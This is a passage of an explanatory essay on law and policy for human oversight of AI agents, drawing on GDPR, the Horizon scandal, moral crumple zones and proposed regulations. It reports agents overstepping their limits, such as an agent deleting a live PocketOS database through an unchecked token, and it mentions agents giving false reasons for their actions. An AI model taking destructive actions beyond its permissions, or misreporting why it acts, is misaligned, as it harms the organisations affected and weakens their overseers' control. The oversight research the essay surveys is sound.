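Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, may in some cases be stricter than the AI Act. It restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, under an EU Court of Justice ruling about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's final decision rests decisively on it, even when an employee has the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still have made an automated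 decision. The court's test depends on what the person contributed, which is a better criterion than whether a person was present. The GDPR restriction protects only people whose data the system processes, so it would not help a company whose agent had wiped its servers.

### Rules for a government's own agents, and standards for everyone else

The Australian Government's rules for its own agencies go further than its cyber security advice. Under an addendum to its technical standard for AI, agencies that use AI agents "must" make a human accountable for decisions that result from an agent's work. The suggested ways of doing this cover decisions an agent makes by itself over many steps. Agencies "must" also keep effective human oversight, which can mean that a person approves actions or monitors the agent and steps in. For irreversible or high-risk actions, the addendum calls for a process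 that lets people intervene.

Naming an official to answer for an agent does little good unless that official can narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off. The addendum would be stronger if it required agencies to give the named official both powers.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but they can still have a large effect because many companies would rather buy a product that meets a recognised standard than work out their own.

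### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and argues that people can't do the job the policies give them, as research on automation shows. In Green's view, the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who has the final say. If something goes wrong, both the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that person. In one of Green's cases, a false facial recognition match in Detroit contributed to a wrongful arrest, and the blame shifted to the front-line police.

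A 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen supports the first step. They gave people pretrial case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and asked them to predict how defendants would behave. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score did alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate the score was. Newer evidence for the same claim comes from the paid testers who stopped 13.6% of an agent's dangerous commands. Practical conditions make matters worse. Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's summary of the article, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

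Verfassungsblog (2025), a website on constitutional law, published an argument that EU rules on human involvement risk creating only the appearance of oversight. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* finds problematic assumptions about human judgement in the AI Act, but still calls oversight a necessary safeguard.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research on human oversight as mixed. Some designs help, such as having a system pass a case to a person when it can't narrow the possible answers down to one. According to the paper, effective oversight requires that the overseer have enough power over the system, enough access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and the right intentions for the role. Even a diligent programmer fails the second condition if they see one command with no sign of its effect on the files. A regulator using this approach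 would ask whether a particular arrangement meets the four conditions, rather than whether human oversight works in general.

The evidence on agents supports Green's argument when people face a stream of routine approvals, and supports the reply when they make occasional, meaningful decisions. People blocked about 60% of unrequested actions when the prompts were few and clear. Green's argument also applies less to other kinds of oversight, because a person who can reverse a payment the next day or cut off an agent's access doesn't have to spot each error as it happens.

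*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three human roles. A person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop monitors and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person *over* the loop sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. It recommends combining them according to the stakes, and notes that all three were designed for systems whose output a human receives. An agent can act before a person sees its output, so limits on access matter more for agents than they did for risk scores.

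Green wants governments to replace faith in individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight, though he doesn't propose removing people. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show by experiment that the planned human oversight works. The agency would then need the public to review and approve this justification through a democratic process. The requirement for evidence would suit companies too. Public approval is harder to apply to them, since the public can't vote on a wholesaler's invoice assistant, but a regulator or an insurer could review the evidence on behalf of the people affected.

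### The person nearest the failure

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined a term for what Green describes in Detroit, the "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. As the nearest person, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, whose crew had to take over suddenly when the automation disconnected.

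The accidents with AI agents follow a similar pattern. Amazon attributed the Kiro disruption to an employee who had set up access controls wrongly, and a Meta spokesperson said an engineer could have prevented the data exposure by making further checks. Both statements may be true, and blaming the operator is convincing because the operator often has made a real mistake. But if the investigation stops there, the company will retrain one engineer and leave the same permissions in place for everyone else.

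Approval prompts can accidentally create a moral crumple zone. Suppose an agent asks a clerk to approve 300 actions a week, and she misses the one that empties a client's account. Her employer chose the agent, gave it access to the account and set the number of prompts, but the log shows only that she approved the transfer. If the employer had set a transfer limit at the bank, the account could not have been emptied, regardless of how carefully she read the prompt.

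An AI system can also fail without anyone being responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes ration shops in India that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The system denied people food that the state was constitutionally committed to providing, and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for the refusal. The paper applies two tests that philosophers use for meaningful human control. A system passes the *tracking* test if its behaviour responds to the reasons people have for wanting it, and the *tracing* test if someone who understood it and could influence it can be held responsible. The ration shops failed both tests. A clerk who approves 300 actions a week may appear to pass the tracing test, but she doesn't, because she doesn't understand most of what she approves.

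### Horizon: when the law assumes the computer is right

In Britain's Horizon scandal, the legal system overtrusted a computer. From 1999, the Post Office required sub-postmasters, who ran its branches, to use an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in the software could make it show money missing from a branch when none was. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up the shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought most of those cases.

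A change in the law made these convictions easier to obtain. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who wanted to use a computer's records in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, on the advice of the Law Commission. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

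The Law Commission opposed the old rule because it was a burden in cases where nobody seriously doubted the computer, and because the accused could still raise a doubt without it. But a sub-postmaster who wanted to question Horizon needed records of its faults, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. Under the presumption, the people with the least information therefore had to prove that the software had failed.

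Even if software is nearly always right, a court that presumes it is correct because of its overall record can be wrong about most of the people accused, because the court sees only the cases in which the software reported a problem. Suppose a network has 10,000 branches, 20 sub-postmasters steal in a given year, and the software wrongly shows a large shortfall at 0.5% of the honest branches (these figures are invented). The software is right about 99.5% of honest sub-postmasters, but it reports about 50 false shortfalls and 20 real ones, so about 71% of the people it implicates are innocent.

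In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained faults that could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 that overturned hundreds more. The Ministry of Justice did not begin asking for evidence on reforming the presumption until January 2025.

A drawback of returning to the old rule is that lawyers could dispute every breath test and phone record. A narrower reform would treat complex software differently from simple devices, and require any organisation that relies on its own system's records to disclose known faults and recent tests. The disclosure requirement would have helped the sub-postmasters most, because it would have given them that evidence.

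An AI agent that works through an employee's account leaves records in the employee's name. If the agent deletes files and a court presumes that the records are correct, the employee has to show that the agent did it, using logs that the employer controls. Giving every agent a separate account is usually recommended as a security measure, but it would also protect employees.

### What else could governments require?

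Several proposals go further than telling someone to monitor the AI system. The table lists what each would have changed at PocketOS, where an agent deleted a live database using a token whose permissions nobody had checked.

| Requirement | What it would change in general | What it might have changed at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Tested evidence that oversight works | Organisations could no longer rely on a reviewer they had never tested | A test would have shown that the deletion needed nobody's approval |
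| A register of agents and permissions | Someone would have to list what each agent can reach | The token might have come to light, if someone had tested it |
| Incident reports | Companies would learn from each other's accidents | A similar deletion 11 days earlier could have served as a warning |
| Liability for whoever grants access | The company that could limit the access would pay for the harm | PocketOS would have owed the rental firms compensation |
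| Outside assessment | Independent testers would check a company's claims | Little, unless the assessors looked at Railway's tokens |
| Recorded conditions for each important choice | Reviewers could test an agent's stated reason | The agent would have had to state what would have stopped it |

Testing reviewers would address overtrust most directly, because it measures how well they catch errors instead of assuming that they do. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they expect little appetite for making it compulsory. Answering planted requests takes staff little time, but writing realistic ones takes more, and a company would have to repeat the test whenever its agent changed significantly. Suppliers could spread the expense by writing one set of test requests for all their customers. As a cheaper alternative,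 Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the legal duty would change as the evidence did.

A register costs even less, and many organisations need one: 82% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had found an agent they didn't know about. The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, which the public could use to see which systems exist. A useful register of agents would also have to record what each agent's credentials permit. Those permissions would have to be tested, because someone filling in the register from memory would have listed Crane's token as only for changing web addresses.

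Incident reports would help fill the gap in knowledge about AI failures. The AI Act's section on serious incidents concerns high-risk systems, so accidents in most offices would go unrecorded. Calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the tasks that went well. The most difficult problem is that reporting conflicts with liability, because a company that reports an accident in detail may be giving evidence to the people who sue it. A regulator could reduce this conflict by keeping reports confidential and publishing only the technical lessons, but victims would then be less informed.

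Liability would change decisions that the other measures do not affect. Suppose it costs a company $1,000 a year to keep an agent's permissions narrow. Broad permissions carry a 1 in 500 chance each year of an accident that would cost the company $200,000 and its customers $2 million. The company's own expected loss is $400 a year, so it saves money by leaving the permissions broad. If it also had to compensate its customers, its expected loss would be $4,400 a year, and narrowing the permissions would save money. However, a small company might go bankrupt before paying the full $2 million, so its owner would have less reason to take care. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive if insurers charged more for broad access.

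If whoever grants the access bore all the liability, suppliers would have little reason to improve their designs. Railway, for example, admitted that its process for creating tokens did not make the narrower choices obvious. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports a legal argument that an AI system that is hard to oversee could count as a defective product, which would spread the responsibility. The EU's new Product Liability Directive could also help spread it, since it treats software as a product. The directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals and doesn't cover data used only for professional purposes, so it would not have helped PocketOS recover its losses.

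Holding the organisation liable also has an advantage over blaming its staff, because the organisation decides how much access an agent gets and how many prompts a clerk must answer. An employer who could shift liability to the clerk would have much less reason to change either.

Outside assessment is most useful when customers can't check a company's claims. Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their makers never intended. METR reviewed the claim in October 2026 and agreed as a best guess, but attributed the low risk more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards.

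Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes the last requirement in the table. He points out that a person who understands nothing about an agent's work can satisfy a rule that requires only approval or rejection. In his scheme, the agent would accompany every consequential choice with a condition, testable by someone else, under which it would have chosen differently. For example, if an agent says "I am deleting this volume because it belongs to the test environment", a reviewer or a simple program could check that reason against the list of live systems before the deletion. An agent can give a false reason, but a check can catch it if the reason makes a testable claim.

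Lumbroso also cites research on felony sentencing in Virginia, which found that judges given identical risk scores used their discretion in ways that differed by race. The system did not require judges to record their individual reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern emerged only in a later statistical study. His evidence that the method is practical comes from his own projects with AI systems, which he presents as illustrations. The method is promising for the few irreversible actions in a task, but if agents had to attach a condition to every step, reviewers would probably skim the conditions as they now skim the prompts.

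### Should people keep the final say?

In November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to AI systems far more capable than themselves. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

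Anthropic responded that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. In his view, AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and an AI that governs society is very different from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

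Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes, but many uses of AI fall in between. A system that sets the chemical dose at one water plant is completing a task. If the same system set the dose at every plant in a country, and no operator could still do the work by hand, it would have a kind of power over the public that nobody had voted to give it. A country could reach that point through a series of small decisions that each handed over only a task.

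Wang and Altman's position leaves a similar question open, because "humans in charge" can describe very different arrangements. All three companies sell agents that can do much of their work without asking. Users are in charge in the sense that they granted the agent its authority and can withdraw it. Whether they also know what the agent is doing depends on the product's limits, records and prompts. The companies' public statements about human control don't settle how strict those should be.
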